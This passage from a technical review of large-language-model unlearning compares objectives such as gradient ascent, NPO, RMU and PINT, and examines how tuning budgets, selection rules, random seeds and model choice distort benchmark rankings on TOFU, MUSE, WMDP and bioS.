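How the model had learned the facts mattered more than this average difference between methods. When Llama-2-7B had learned the facts to forget and the facts to keep from the same flowing paragraphs, gradient ascent on several new paraphrases gave an area of 0.49, no better than indiscriminate forgetting. When the paragraphs instead listed each fact in its own sentence, the area was 0.60.

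Dividing by the starting scores is essential. The same study reports an area without this division, which joins every curve to the point (1, 1). The Llama model trained on single TOFU answers gave unseen wordings an average probability of 0.12 before unlearning. If retained facts start at about the same level, the joining line contributes about 0.49 to the area, and the unlearning run can add at most $0.12^2$, or 0.014. All six unnormalized areas for this model are 0.50, even though the normalized ones range from 0.54 to 0.65.

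### Seven methods on eight benchmarks

The largest published comparison of trade-off curves appears to be the November 2026 study by Shkabrii and colleagues. They compared PINT with gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains the model toward its original predictions but with the tokens to be forgotten made less likely. The eight benchmarks were TOFU with three sizes of forget set, MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books, WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, and a test with poisoned training data. They tried about 2,400 settings, an average of about 43 for each method on each benchmark, which took about 2,000 hours on H100 graphics processors.

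Within each benchmark, all methods used the same model, data, optimizer, batch size, training length and random seed. On the seven benchmarks other than the poison test, Shkabrii and colleagues started the search for each method from published settings. They extended the range in both directions until the weakest runs barely changed the model and the strongest reached the target level of forgetting. They then added intermediate values wherever a small change in a setting had a large effect. This prevents a method's forgetting from looking narrow only because its settings were too weak.

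The number of settings they varied differed between methods, however:

| Method | Tuned on every benchmark | Tuned on some benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| PINT | Learning rate, forget weight | None |
| Gradient ascent | Learning rate | None |
| Gradient difference | Learning rate | Retain weight |
| NPO | Learning rate, $\beta$ | Retain weight, type of retain loss |
| SimNPO | Learning rate, $\beta$ | Forget weight, margin, retain weight |
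| UNDIAL | Learning rate, size of the reduction | Retain weight, type of retain loss |
| RMU | Learning rate, $c$ | Retain weight, layer |

PINT's mean area was 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.90. The mean counts the three TOFU tests as one, so it averages six values. PINT had the largest area or came within 1% of it on six of the eight benchmarks, and trailed by more than 1% on the other two.

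PINT's lead was largest on the poison test. During the model's original training, other researchers had added random noise to the inputs of some sequences, and a statistical test can detect whether a model was trained on a particular noise pattern. The task was to make 48 of these patterns undetectable. PINT did so while keeping 91% of the model's original utility, measured by how well it predicts ordinary text, compared with 63% for the best competitor. Each method had nine runs on this test, with a checkpoint every 25 steps, so PINT's lead here did not come from having more runs.

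The poison test makes up a sixth of the mean, so a lead of 0.30 on it, with ties on everything else, would produce a gap of 0.05 in the mean area. The overall figures therefore don't show that PINT is better by 0.05 on a typical benchmark.

On MUSE's news articles, the position of the curves depends heavily on how one measures forgetting, because models stop reciting the text long before they fail questions about it. At the target for word-for-word recall, gradient ascent kept 83% of its utility and RMU kept 68%, both less than PINT did. The area is calculated from the questions, which are the harder test of forgetting.

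None of the eight benchmarks compares the original wording with a reworded version. TOFU tests the model on the questions it saw during unlearning, and the poison test checks the forgotten sequences, so four of the eight measure only how well the model forgot its forget set. The two MUSE and two WMDP tests measure a kind of breadth, because the forget set is running text and the test consists of questions. Only bioS, which the researchers ran separately from the eight, has held-out phrasings. The mean area is therefore good evidence about the overall trade-off but weak evidence about forgetting on reworded questions.

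Shkabrii and colleagues also invented PINT, and their tuning choices could have favoured it. They tuned PINT's retain weight on every benchmark, but tuned the equivalent weight for gradient difference only on TOFU and the poison test. On MUSE and WMDP, they varied only gradient difference's learning rate. In the experiments by Bu and colleagues, changing the retain share alone was enough to turn a ruined model into one that had forgotten almost nothing, so tuning the weight on MUSE and WMDP might have raised gradient difference's curve there.

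The other choice was which weights each method could change. On WMDP, PINT and RMU updated only one group of weights in three layers, while the remaining methods updated the whole model. Zhou and colleagues had found that restricting the update can greatly widen the range of usable learning rates, even with the same objective. Part of PINT's advantage over NPO or gradient difference on WMDP could therefore come from updating fewer weights. This doesn't apply to its comparison with RMU there, since both changed the same weights.

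### The model also moves the curve

A trade-off curve describes an objective applied to a particular model with particular data. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the objectives fixed and varied the model. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text.

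The models differed in how far training had separated biology from other topics. For the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training, biology articles could change only a small set of weights, and a tenth of the other articles ran with those weights switched off. By three measures of distance between the models' internal activations, biology and other topics became more separate as this share of training grew, with the biggest jump between 40 and 60%.

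Wybitul and colleagues then ran weighted gradient ascent, RMU and weight divergence regularization, which trains on the retain set while pushing the model's weights away from their original values. Each curve came from four to six settings, with five random seeds per setting. They measured forgetting as the rise in prediction loss on biology articles left out of both training and unlearning, so the curves reflect forgetting of the subject and not just of the text in the forget set.

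At a rise of 0.4 in that loss, the damage to retained topics was about a quarter as large in the most separated models as in the least separated one, both with weighted gradient ascent and with RMU. With weight divergence regularization, the damage was lower by a factor of only about 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped. The RMU results didn't strictly follow the order of separation either, since the model with a 20% share did about as well as the most separated ones.

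The tests also covered medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology but were not used in unlearning. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage in the least separated model as in the most separated ones. Weight divergence regularization produced the same order, though the errors overlapped, and RMU's curves showed no clear order.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than the separation between topics, and their models are very small by current standards. Still, the fourfold difference arose without any change of objective, so curves from papers that use different models can't be compared directly.

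The objective also mattered. RMU damaged retained topics about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularization did. Wybitul and colleagues did not set out to rank methods and tried few settings for each, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by tuning alone.

*Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) argues that better selection of the forget and retain sets can also move the whole curve outward. A fair comparison of objectives should therefore hold both sets fixed too.

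### More runs, test scores and random seeds

Adding a run to a trade-off curve can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Suppose method B in the invented example gets one more run, with forgetting at 0.7 and utility at 0.90. This run fills part of the gap between B's first two points and increases B's area from 0.830 to 0.870. B now leads A by 0.035, although its objective is the same. Giving each method the same number of trials removes the most obvious form of this advantage.

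Chance produces a similar bias, because the curve keeps the luckiest runs. If thirty settings all have a true utility of 0.80 at the same level of forgetting, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the thirty will score about 0.84 on average, while the best of three will score about 0.82. A method with more runs near a given level of forgetting will look better there even if its settings are no better.

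Shkabrii and colleagues ran each setting with one random seed and used the same test scores to plot the runs and to choose which ones belonged to the curve. This favors runs that scored well by chance. Sharing a seed across methods does not remove the bias, because the same seed can raise one objective's scores and lower another's. Their MUSE scores come from only 100 questions about forgotten text and 100 about retained text, so small differences in area on that benchmark mean little. Ji and colleagues got lower forget quality for NPO on TOFU's 1% forget set than the original paper had reported, and attributed this to sensitivity to the seed.

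*Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) handles chance variation better. It tunes each method first, then varies unlearning strength and repeats the whole process with five seeds on TOFU's 10% forget set. After two runs at extreme strengths, it chooses the remaining strengths where the probability of the forgotten answers changes fastest. Averaging the five curves and adding error bars shows whether a gap between two methods is larger than the variation between seeds.

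Researchers can also fit a smooth curve through all of a method's runs instead of keeping only the best. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) did this for RMU, SimNPO and a preference-based refusal method on WMDP, and found that RMU forgot more than the other two when utility stayed reasonably high. Extra runs don't automatically raise a fitted curve, but every bad setting in the search lowers it, including settings that no one would use.

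Researchers can choose settings on one set of questions and plot the results on another, so that test scores don't determine which runs are included. Chew and colleagues kept the test data out of the choice by using only the examples from unlearning itself. Results on those examples overstated forgetting, so the setting that looks best on them may not produce the broadest forgetting. A separate set of reworded questions would be a better basis for choosing settings.

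Training on answers from the utility test can also inflate a curve. On TOFU, the curves for NPO and UNDIAL rose above the original model's utility because both methods trained on retain-set answers that are also part of the utility test. Shkabrii and colleagues counted any utility above the original as 100% when they computed the areas. This removes the excess but can still hide damage. If unlearning lowers a model's utility by ten points and training on the test answers raises it by ten, the model appears unharmed, even if it has lost knowledge that the test doesn't cover. Their MUSE tests avoid this problem by measuring utility with questions about retained texts that played no part in unlearning.

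## Tuning budgets and the choice of the final model

Few papers include a whole trade-off curve. In most, researchers try some settings for each objective, pick one model per objective, and compare those models in a table. The ranking then depends on which settings they tried, how many, and their selection rule, meaning the score they used to pick one model from all of a method's runs.

### One learning rate for every objective

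Chew and colleagues found that changing a shared learning rate reversed the ranking of RMU and the KL variant of gradient ascent on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They scored each model on held-out examples by its average on retained knowledge minus its average on forgotten knowledge. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU scored clearly higher and the KL variant seemed to do nothing. At $5\times10^{-5}$, the KL variant scored much higher than RMU.

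Benchmarks often use the same settings for every unlearning method. Chew and colleagues' comparison covers eight earlier benchmarks for models that take images and text. Five of them did this, two tuned each method separately, and one didn't list its settings.

Chew and colleagues then tuned each of nine methods separately. They tried four learning rates for every method that trains the model's weights, and three values of a method-specific constant for NPO, RMU and SCRUB. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. The table gives held-out scores for seven methods, calculated from the published averages, and the learning rate the search chose for each. An asterisk marks the highest rate tried.

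| Objective | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Rate | Qwen3-VL-8B | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 60.9 | $5\times10^{-5}$* | 53.6 | $10^{-5}$* |
| Refusal training | 34.4 | $2\times10^{-4}$* | 31.4 | $2\times10^{-4}$* |
| KL variant | 34.0 | $5\times10^{-5}$* | 0.6 | $2\times10^{-5}$* |
| SCRUB | 31.1 | $10^{-4}$* | 59.0 | $10^{-4}$* |
| RMU | 17.9 | $5\times10^{-5}$* | 31.3 | $5\times10^{-5}$* |
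| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | $10^{-6}$ | −0.6 | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| NPO | −0.1 | $10^{-5}$ | −1.2 | $10^{-5}$* |

Gradient difference, one of the oldest objectives, ranks first on LLaVA and second on Qwen. NPO ranks last of the nine on both, even though the search tried six settings for it and four for gradient difference.

However, this is weak evidence against NPO's forget loss. Gradient ascent scores almost the same as NPO, and the paper describes both without a retain term, while gradient difference, SCRUB and the KL variant all train on the retain set. A score near zero means that the model lost about as much of the knowledge it should retain as of the knowledge it should forget, as we would expect without retain data. NPO with a retain term might have ranked much higher.

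The new ranking also contradicts an earlier one. MANU, which prunes neurons important for the forget set, had beaten gradient difference on MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark that used one configuration for all methods. In the new ranking, MANU is sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen. Tuning may not fully explain the difference, because MLLMU-Bench also tests invented facts that the model learned in fine-tuning, while the new comparison uses real people and objects.

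### Why the longer search tends to win

Suppose two objectives are equally good, and a setting picked at random for either one gives a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All of $n$ independent scores fall below $x$ with probability $x^n$, so the best of them has an expected value of

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Seven tries give an expected best score of 0.875 and 21 tries give 0.955. The difference of 0.08 comes entirely from the search.

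The longer search has the advantage even if the scores aren't uniformly distributed. If each of the 28 settings is equally likely to be the best, the best one is among the longer search's 21 settings with probability 21/28, or 75%.

Some published searches are this unequal. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an objective that lowers the probability of the forget-set answer and of the model's own most confident alternatives, which are often rewordings of the same fact. The objective has two versions, one that works on single tokens and one that works on whole answers sampled from the model. The table shows how many settings the paper lists for each objective, and the expected best score if all the objectives were equally good and the scores were uniformly distributed.

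| Objective | Settings | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 0.500 |
| Gradient difference | 7 | 0.875 |
| NPO | 12 | 0.923 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 18 | 0.947 |
| SimNPO | 20 | 0.952 |
| RMU | 21 | 0.955 |
| Their own, token version | 25 | 0.962 |
| Their own, whole-answer version | 25 | 0.962 |

If the objectives were equally good and their scores independent, either new version would beat gradient ascent 96% of the time (25/26), gradient difference 78% of the time (25/32), and RMU only 54% of the time. The bias is therefore serious against the oldest baselines and slight against RMU, the most heavily tuned one. The new objective may still be better than all of them, but readers can't tell from a table of best scores how much of its lead comes from its quality and how much from its longer search.

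The formula probably overstates the advantage, because neighbouring settings tend to give similar scores and 21 settings are rarely equivalent to 21 independent draws. The advantage also shrinks when scores vary little. If every setting scores between 0.60 and 0.70, the best of seven averages 0.688 and the best of 21 averages 0.695. A long search therefore helps most with objectives that are sensitive to their settings, and the sweeps described earlier suggest that many unlearning objectives are sensitive in this way.

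Li and colleagues also fixed the learning rate at $10^{-5}$ and the training length at ten epochs for every objective on TOFU. They did not tune gradient ascent because it has no hyperparameters of its own, but its strength depends almost entirely on the learning rate and the number of steps. In one of their examples, the gradient-ascent model answers a question about a fictitious author's parents by repeating the word "always". A lower learning rate might have avoided this collapse, so the result reflects that one setting more than how well gradient ascent can do. The fixed settings disadvantaged gradient difference less, because changing its retain weight also changes how strongly it forgets.

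### What counts as an equal budget

The most common standard is an equal number of trials. Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight methods 27 trials, because tuning can greatly improve even simple baselines. The grids they print contain 27 combinations for five of the methods, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 each for gradient difference and one form of refusal training. This mismatch matters little, because under the uniform assumption, going from 20 trials to 27 raises the expected best score by only 0.012.

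The same number of trials can take different amounts of compute. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that seven tuning runs on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 1.27 GPU-hours for gradient difference and 2.44 for NPO. NPO needs the original model's probabilities as well as the current model's, which probably explains most of the extra time. With equal compute, gradient difference would get 13 runs for NPO's seven. Equal compute is a sensible rule for a developer who has to choose a method on a fixed budget, but equal trials are the better standard for finding out which loss function generalizes better, because the compute each run takes is irrelevant to that question.

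Neither standard guarantees that the search covers each method's useful range. In the grids by Dorna and colleagues, NPO's 27 trials combine three learning rates, three retain weights and three values of $\beta$. Gradient difference has no $\beta$, so even with 20 trials it covers more values of the two settings the methods share, with five learning rates and four retain weights.

In GEMMU, 11 of the 16 learning-rate searches (eight methods on two models) chose the highest rate tried, which suggests poor coverage because an even higher rate might have worked better. The KL variant on Qwen is the clearest case. Its range stopped at $2\times10^{-5}$, where its average score on forgotten knowledge had fallen only from 73.0 to 70.9, and it ranked seventh. On LLaVA, the range went up to $5\times10^{-5}$, the same average fell from 60.6 to 23.6, and the variant ranked third. It probably ranked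 low on Qwen because the search never applied it strongly enough.

The remedy is to extend the range until the best setting lies inside it, much as Shkabrii and colleagues did when they searched in both directions for PINT and its competitors. This can require unequal numbers of trials. An objective that works only in a narrow band of learning rates needs more closely spaced values than one that works almost anywhere, and a strict limit on trials would penalize it for being hard to tune. Results with and without such a limit are both worth reporting, since users have to run the search too. But only the comparison in which every objective's range is well covered tests whether one loss function causes broader forgetting than another.

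Researchers who propose a new method can also tune the baselines more thoroughly than their own method. A longer search helps whichever method receives it, so a win against better-tuned baselines is more convincing. The organisers of the NeurIPS unlearning competition deliberately gave their baselines this advantage.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) set a well-known precedent outside unlearning with *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced DomainBed, a test suite for classifiers that must work on kinds of data they were not trained on. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training performed as well as the specialised methods, and they argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for model selection.

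### The score that picks the model

Dorna and colleagues' comparison shows how much the selection rule matters. They ran all eight methods on TOFU's 10% forget set with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and gave each chosen model three scores between 0 and 1:

- Forgetting combines four memorization measures, including extraction strength and the probability of a paraphrased answer.
- Utility combines TOFU's model utility with a check that answers about the forgotten authors are still fluent.
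- Privacy measures how closely the model resembles one retrained without the forget set when attacked with four membership inference tests, which try to detect whether a text was in the training data.

Dorna and colleagues picked one model per method by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out of this step because a developer normally has no retrained model to compare with. They then ranked the chosen models by the harmonic mean of all three scores. The last column below is recalculated from forgetting and utility alone.

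| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Alternative answers | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Refusal, prediction loss | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
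| Refusal, preference loss | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

When the score includes privacy, SimNPO ranks first and gradient difference last. Removing privacy from the score moves gradient difference to first and SimNPO to sixth, although the models are the same. The scores recalculated without privacy match the paper's appendix to within 0.01 for all eight methods. For the retrained model, the appendix lists 0.58, but forgetting and utility alone give 0.47. The 0.58 seems to be the three-part score, which includes privacy, carried over.

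With that correction, six of the eight methods score higher on forgetting than a model retrained without the forgotten authors, which scores only 0.31 because it still guesses some words correctly. A selection rule based on forgetting and utility therefore keeps favouring stronger unlearning past the point where the model resembles the retrained one.

The ranking then penalizes the high forgetting that the selection rule favoured. Gradient difference's score of 0.009 comes from one of its 20 settings, chosen for high forgetting and good utility. A gentler run, with a lower learning rate or a higher retain weight, might have scored much better on privacy. The low score is good evidence that this model over-unlearned, but not that gradient difference always does.

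The same selection procedure chose a SimNPO model whose forgetting was close to the retrained model's, 0.32 against 0.31. It would have chosen a run with much more forgetting and nearly the same utility, so SimNPO's grid evidently contained none. Either the objective avoids over-unlearning by design, or the grid stopped before reaching settings that cause it. If the grid was the reason, SimNPO ranks first partly because its search was limited, whereas a limited search usually hurts a method's ranking.

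The averaging method also affects the ranking. The harmonic mean stays close to its lowest input, so a privacy score near zero brings the total close to zero whatever the other two scores are. A simple average of the same three scores would leave SimNPO first at 0.65 and move gradient difference from last to second at 0.59.

The forgetting column is the most relevant to breadth because Dorna and colleagues measured forgetting with paraphrased questions. Gradient difference scored far higher than SimNPO on forgetting (0.97 against 0.32) but lower on utility (0.79 against 1.00). Comparing the two methods at equal utility would require other models from Dorna and colleagues' collection.

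The rule in GEMMU has a different weakness, which is that a method can gain by improving the model's answers to the retained questions beyond their original level, because the rule subtracts the forgotten average from the retained one. On LLaVA's fill-in-the-blank questions about photographs, the retained score rose from 40 to 55 with gradient difference and to 88 with refusal training. The KL variant, which doesn't train on the correct answers, barely improved on them. Capping every retained average at its original value leaves gradient difference first on LLaVA but moves refusal training from second to fourth, behind the KL variant and SCRUB.

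The wording of the test questions can also affect which model is chosen. *Unlearning That Lasts* counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase of the question, both alone and after a few unrelated questions with their answers. With 15 paraphrases per fact, measured accuracy on the forget set after unlearning was up to 43% higher than with a single question. In another test, on facts about famous people, replacing ROUGE with a language model as judge changed the ranking of the methods. A search that tests only one wording could therefore select a model that still answers correctly when the question is phrased differently.

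The number of paraphrases has to be equal too. Suppose each wording independently has a 5% chance of getting a model to reveal a fact. The model then fails a test with nine wordings 37% of the time, because $1-0.95^9 = 0.37$, and a test with 15 wordings 54% of the time. The strict test measures breadth better, but its scores are comparable only between models tested on the same questions.

### Differences between random seeds

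A new random seed changes the order of the training examples and sometimes other random choices, so the same setting can give different scores. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment on mathematical reasoning, results from three seeds differed by up to almost three percentage points. Chew and colleagues used a single seed for every method. Gradient difference's lead of 26 points on LLaVA is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.4-point gap between refusal training and the KL variant may well be. On Qwen, refusal training leads RMU by less than 0.1 points.

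Suppose scores on a scale from 0 to 1 vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two methods, each averaged over $k$ seeds, then has a standard deviation of

$$0.02\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.$$

The 0.01 gap between SimNPO and RMU in the three-part ranking would reach twice this standard deviation only with 32 seeds per method. The 0.39 gap between gradient difference and SimNPO in the ranking without privacy would be obvious from one run of each. Extra seeds are therefore most useful for comparing methods with close scores.

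The setting chosen by a hyperparameter search scored best partly by luck. Rerunning that setting with new seeds and reporting only the new results removes the bias from that luck. An objective whose search found a better setting still has a real advantage, so the searches have to be comparable.

### Settings that fail to transfer

Researchers often copy a baseline's settings from an earlier paper instead of tuning them. Yang and colleagues found that settings tuned on one model or dataset frequently fail on others. Under the same settings, for example, Qwen models over-unlearned more than Llama models did.

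Copied settings can also fail because of how a model learned the facts. Chew and colleagues paired real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with invented ones. The models already knew the real subjects and learned the invented ones through fine-tuning. With identical NPO settings, knowledge of the invented subjects dropped sharply in the first pass, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. The difference was similar but smaller when averaged over all eight methods that train weights.

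A setting that suits TOFU's invented facts may be much too weak for facts from a model's original training. An objective run with settings copied from a TOFU paper could do worse than other objectives at unlearning real knowledge for that reason alone.

Settings copied from another benchmark still make a reasonable starting point. When Yang and colleagues moved from TOFU to MUSE and WMDP, they began with each method's best TOFU setting and made five more tuning runs. They report that this was generally a faster way to find suitable settings than starting over.

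### A cheaper search

Tuning takes a lot of compute partly because the training loss poorly predicts which run is best. As Yang and colleagues varied the weights, the training loss changed steadily, while the balance of forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. Researchers therefore have to finish each run and test the model to know whether a setting is good.

*UnlearningSoup* replaces most of these runs with weight mixing, which Wang and colleagues had used to bring models to the same utility. Its faster version, EfficientSoup, starts with two unlearning runs at the objective's default settings that differ only in their random seed. It mixes the better model with the original one in various proportions, using a binary search, and keeps the best mixture. It then mixes that model with the second unlearned one in the same way. The search minimizes

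$$100\sqrt{E_f^2 + (1-E_r)^2},$$

where $E_f$ and $E_r$ are extraction strength on the forget set and on retained data. This is the distance from a perfect model, which would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Testing a mixture on extraction strength alone takes about three seconds for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, while one training run of gradient difference takes about ten minutes. On TOFU, the whole procedure used roughly 70% less GPU time than a search with seven training runs.

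Yang and colleagues compared the two searches for seven objectives and six models on TOFU's 10% forget set. The table shows their combined score for forgetting and retention, on a scale from 0 to 10, for two of the objectives.

| Model | Gradient difference, tuned | Gradient difference, mixed | SimNPO, tuned | SimNPO, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 6.12 | 7.36 | 6.89 | 7.10 |
| Llama 3B | 5.64 | 7.78 | 7.11 | 7.35 |
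| Llama 8B | 6.23 | 7.19 | 7.12 | 7.32 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 6.32 | 7.18 | 6.21 | 6.84 |
| Qwen 3B | 6.37 | 7.29 | 6.70 | 7.13 |
| Qwen 7B | 6.01 | 7.16 | 7.04 | 7.17 |

After seven tuning runs each, SimNPO leads gradient difference on five of the six models, and by 0.73 on average over all six. After mixing, gradient difference leads on four, and by 0.17 on average. The equal tuning budget had understated how well gradient difference can perform. Its default settings tend to over-unlearn, so it can gain more from mixing, which moves the model back toward the original. Much of SimNPO's lead may therefore have come from a difference in unlearning strength.

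The gap between the best and worst of all seven objectives also shrinks on every model, from 2.2 to 1.3 on average, so the better search removes about two fifths of the apparent difference. The token version of Li and colleagues' objective comes first on all six models both before and after mixing. Here it had the same seven tuning runs as the others, so a longer search can't explain its lead. However, Qizhou Wang and Bo Han worked on both papers.

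However, the combined score is a questionable basis for ranking. It is the root mean square of a forgetting score and a retention score, so a model with a perfect 10 for forgetting and 0 for retention would get $10/\sqrt{2}$, or about 7.07. That is higher than the score of any tuned gradient-difference model in the table. The harmonic mean that Dorna and colleagues used would give such a model 0.

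Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the answers to questions about the forgotten authors on whether they were fluent, gave a relevant refusal, invented no facts, and avoided the correct answer. After mixing, gradient difference scored between 0.5 and 2.2 out of 10 on the six models and SimNPO between 4.4 and 6.4, even though gradient difference had overtaken SimNPO on the statistics.

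## Differences between objectives that remain after tuning

Better tuning can reverse the ranking of two objectives without removing every difference between them. When Yang and colleagues moved gradient difference ahead of SimNPO by mixing weights, the gradient difference models still gave far worse answers about the forgotten authors. Some objectives also differ in which facts they remove, and in a few experiments this difference remained after a search over settings.

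### Distance and direction

The learning rate and the number of steps mainly determine how far a run moves the weights, while the objective determines the direction. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang and colleagues separate these two effects with an approximation. Let $L(D)$ be the prediction loss on some set of text $D$, and let $L_u$ be the unlearning objective. They add up the gradient steps of a run and treat the loss as linear in the resulting change of weights. A run of $k$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ then changes the loss on $D$ by about

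$$\Delta L(D) \approx -\eta k\kappa\,\nabla L(D)\cdot\nabla L_u,$$

where $\kappa$ is a roughly constant correction for the way gradients change during the run. They call the dot product the gradient effect. It should be clearly negative on the forget set, so that the loss there rises, and zero or positive on everything else.

The same formula applies to breadth of forgetting. Take reworded questions about the forgotten facts as one set and questions about retained facts as another, and divide the two changes:

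$$\frac{\Delta L(\text{reworded})}{\Delta L(\text{retained})} \approx \frac{\nabla L(\text{reworded})\cdot\nabla L_u}{\nabla L(\text{retained})\cdot\nabla L_u}.$$

The learning rate and the number of steps cancel in the ratio of the two loss increases, as strength did in the matched-utility comparison. If the dot products are $-4$ and $-2$, the loss on reworded questions rises twice as fast as the loss on retained facts. For an objective with dot products of $-4$ and $-0.5$, it rises eight times as fast. Raising the first objective's ratio from two to eight requires a different gradient.

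The approximation holds only while the weights stay close to their starting values, so Wang and colleagues recompute the gradient effect at every step. They ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps with TOFU's 5% forget set. Before about step 20, forgetting could outweigh the damage to retained data, but later the damage was as large or larger. A stronger run computes its later gradients at different weights, so strength also affects direction to some extent.

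### Which tokens carry the update

Gradient ascent and several of its successors all change the weights by a sum over the tokens of the forgotten answers,

$$-\eta\sum_i w_i\,\nabla\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of token $i$. They differ in the weight $w_i$. As before, $r$ is the current probability of an answer divided by its original probability, and $r_i$ is the same ratio for one token.

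| Objective | Weight on each token |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $1$ |
| Weighted gradient ascent | $p_i^{\alpha}$ |
| NPO | $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ |
| Token-level NPO | $2r_i^\beta/(1+r_i^\beta)$ |

The gradient of $\log p_i$ with respect to the model's raw scores for each possible next token has absolute values that sum to $2(1-p_i)$. This sum is 0.2 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.8 for a token with probability 0.1, so gradient ascent pushes nine times as hard on the less likely token. Weighted gradient ascent with $\alpha = 5$, the value Wang and colleagues chose for the 5% forget set, pushes 6,561 times as hard on the more likely token. Raising the learning rate doesn't change these ratios, because it multiplies the push on both tokens equally.

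According to Wang and colleagues, gradient ascent does excessive damage because it keeps lowering the probability of tokens that are already improbable. They compare the weighted version to early stopping, since its updates shrink as the answer becomes less probable. Part of its advantage therefore comes from weaker unlearning, which a shorter run of ordinary gradient ascent could partly reproduce.

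*Unlearning That Lasts* analyses a similar difference between two ways of teaching a model to reply "No idea". One minimizes the KL divergence to the refusal. The other minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that can't grow without limit. If $q$ is the current probability of the next refusal token, the gradients on the model's raw scores have sizes

$$2(1-q) \quad\text{and}\quad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}.$$

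| $q$ | KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.067 |

For a single token, the KL and Jensen-Shannon gradients point in the same direction, but the KL gradient is about 43 times as large at $q = 0.01$ and only about three times as large at $q = 0.9$, so no constant factor can match them throughout a run. In the paper's experiment, KL training caused an early loss of utility that further training didn't repair, while utility stayed stable under the Jensen-Shannon loss. But a lower forget weight or a slower start might have prevented that early loss, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that tuning can't close the gap.

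Weights based on probability can keep gradient ascent working on tokens that don't carry the fact to be forgotten. In "Her father was a florist", "was" stays probable after the model has forgotten the occupation, because the grammar makes it likely, so weighted gradient ascent keeps lowering its probability. *Learning What to Forget* calls such tokens structural and calls tokens like "florist" forget-specific. It defines a token as forget-specific if the model can forget it and still reach the lowest possible loss on the retain set.

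To apply this definition, the paper trains a small scorer that reads the model's hidden state at each token and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Every weight starts at one half, and training alternates between the scorer and the model. A penalty keeps the average weight near a chosen value, since the scorer could otherwise remove all conflict by setting every weight to zero. The learned weights improved the balance of forgetting and retention for all four forget losses tested, including NPO and SimNPO. This suggests that the choice of tokens matters whichever loss is used, although part of the gain may come from tuning the hyperparameters that the scorer adds.

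Wang and colleagues also tested how token weights affect forgetting on reworded questions. The table shows extraction strength on these questions for Llama-2-7B after unlearning TOFU's 10% forget set. Every method used a KL retain term, five passes and the same learning rate.

| Objective | Retained facts | Forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.530 | 0.310 |
| NPO | 0.109 | 0.144 |
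| RMU | 0.202 | 0.017 |
| Token-level NPO | 0.269 | 0.017 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.429 | 0.012 |

Weighted gradient ascent forgot more and retained more than NPO, here and in four of the five other combinations of model and forget set. A difference in strength alone can't explain this, since greater strength normally lowers both scores, but NPO's poor settings here can. NPO kept only 20% of its retained score. In Qizhou Wang's earlier matched-utility comparison, a better-tuned NPO run mixed with the original model kept 96% and still forgot slightly more, with a forget score of 0.124. Much of NPO's deficit in the table therefore comes from tuning. Weighted gradient ascent may still be better, since it reached a forget score of 0.012 while keeping 81%, but the comparison doesn't include a tuned NPO run at that level of retention.

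### Forgetting an occupation but keeping a major

The bioS test gives stronger evidence that the objective matters, because the facts to forget (occupations) and the facts to keep (majors) concern the same people. RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on the occupations close to guessing. Averaged over three random seeds, accuracy on the majors ended at 19% with RMU and 97% with PINT, and tuning RMU did not close the gap. Weaker forgetting can't explain PINT's better retention, since both methods had removed nearly all the occupations.

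Shkabrii and colleagues assigned 16 people to each combination of eight occupations and eight majors, so knowing a person's occupation doesn't help predict their major. They taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model every fact in four wordings and tested the model on two others. The forget set covered the occupations of 256 target people, and the retain set covered the majors of 256 people, half of them targets.

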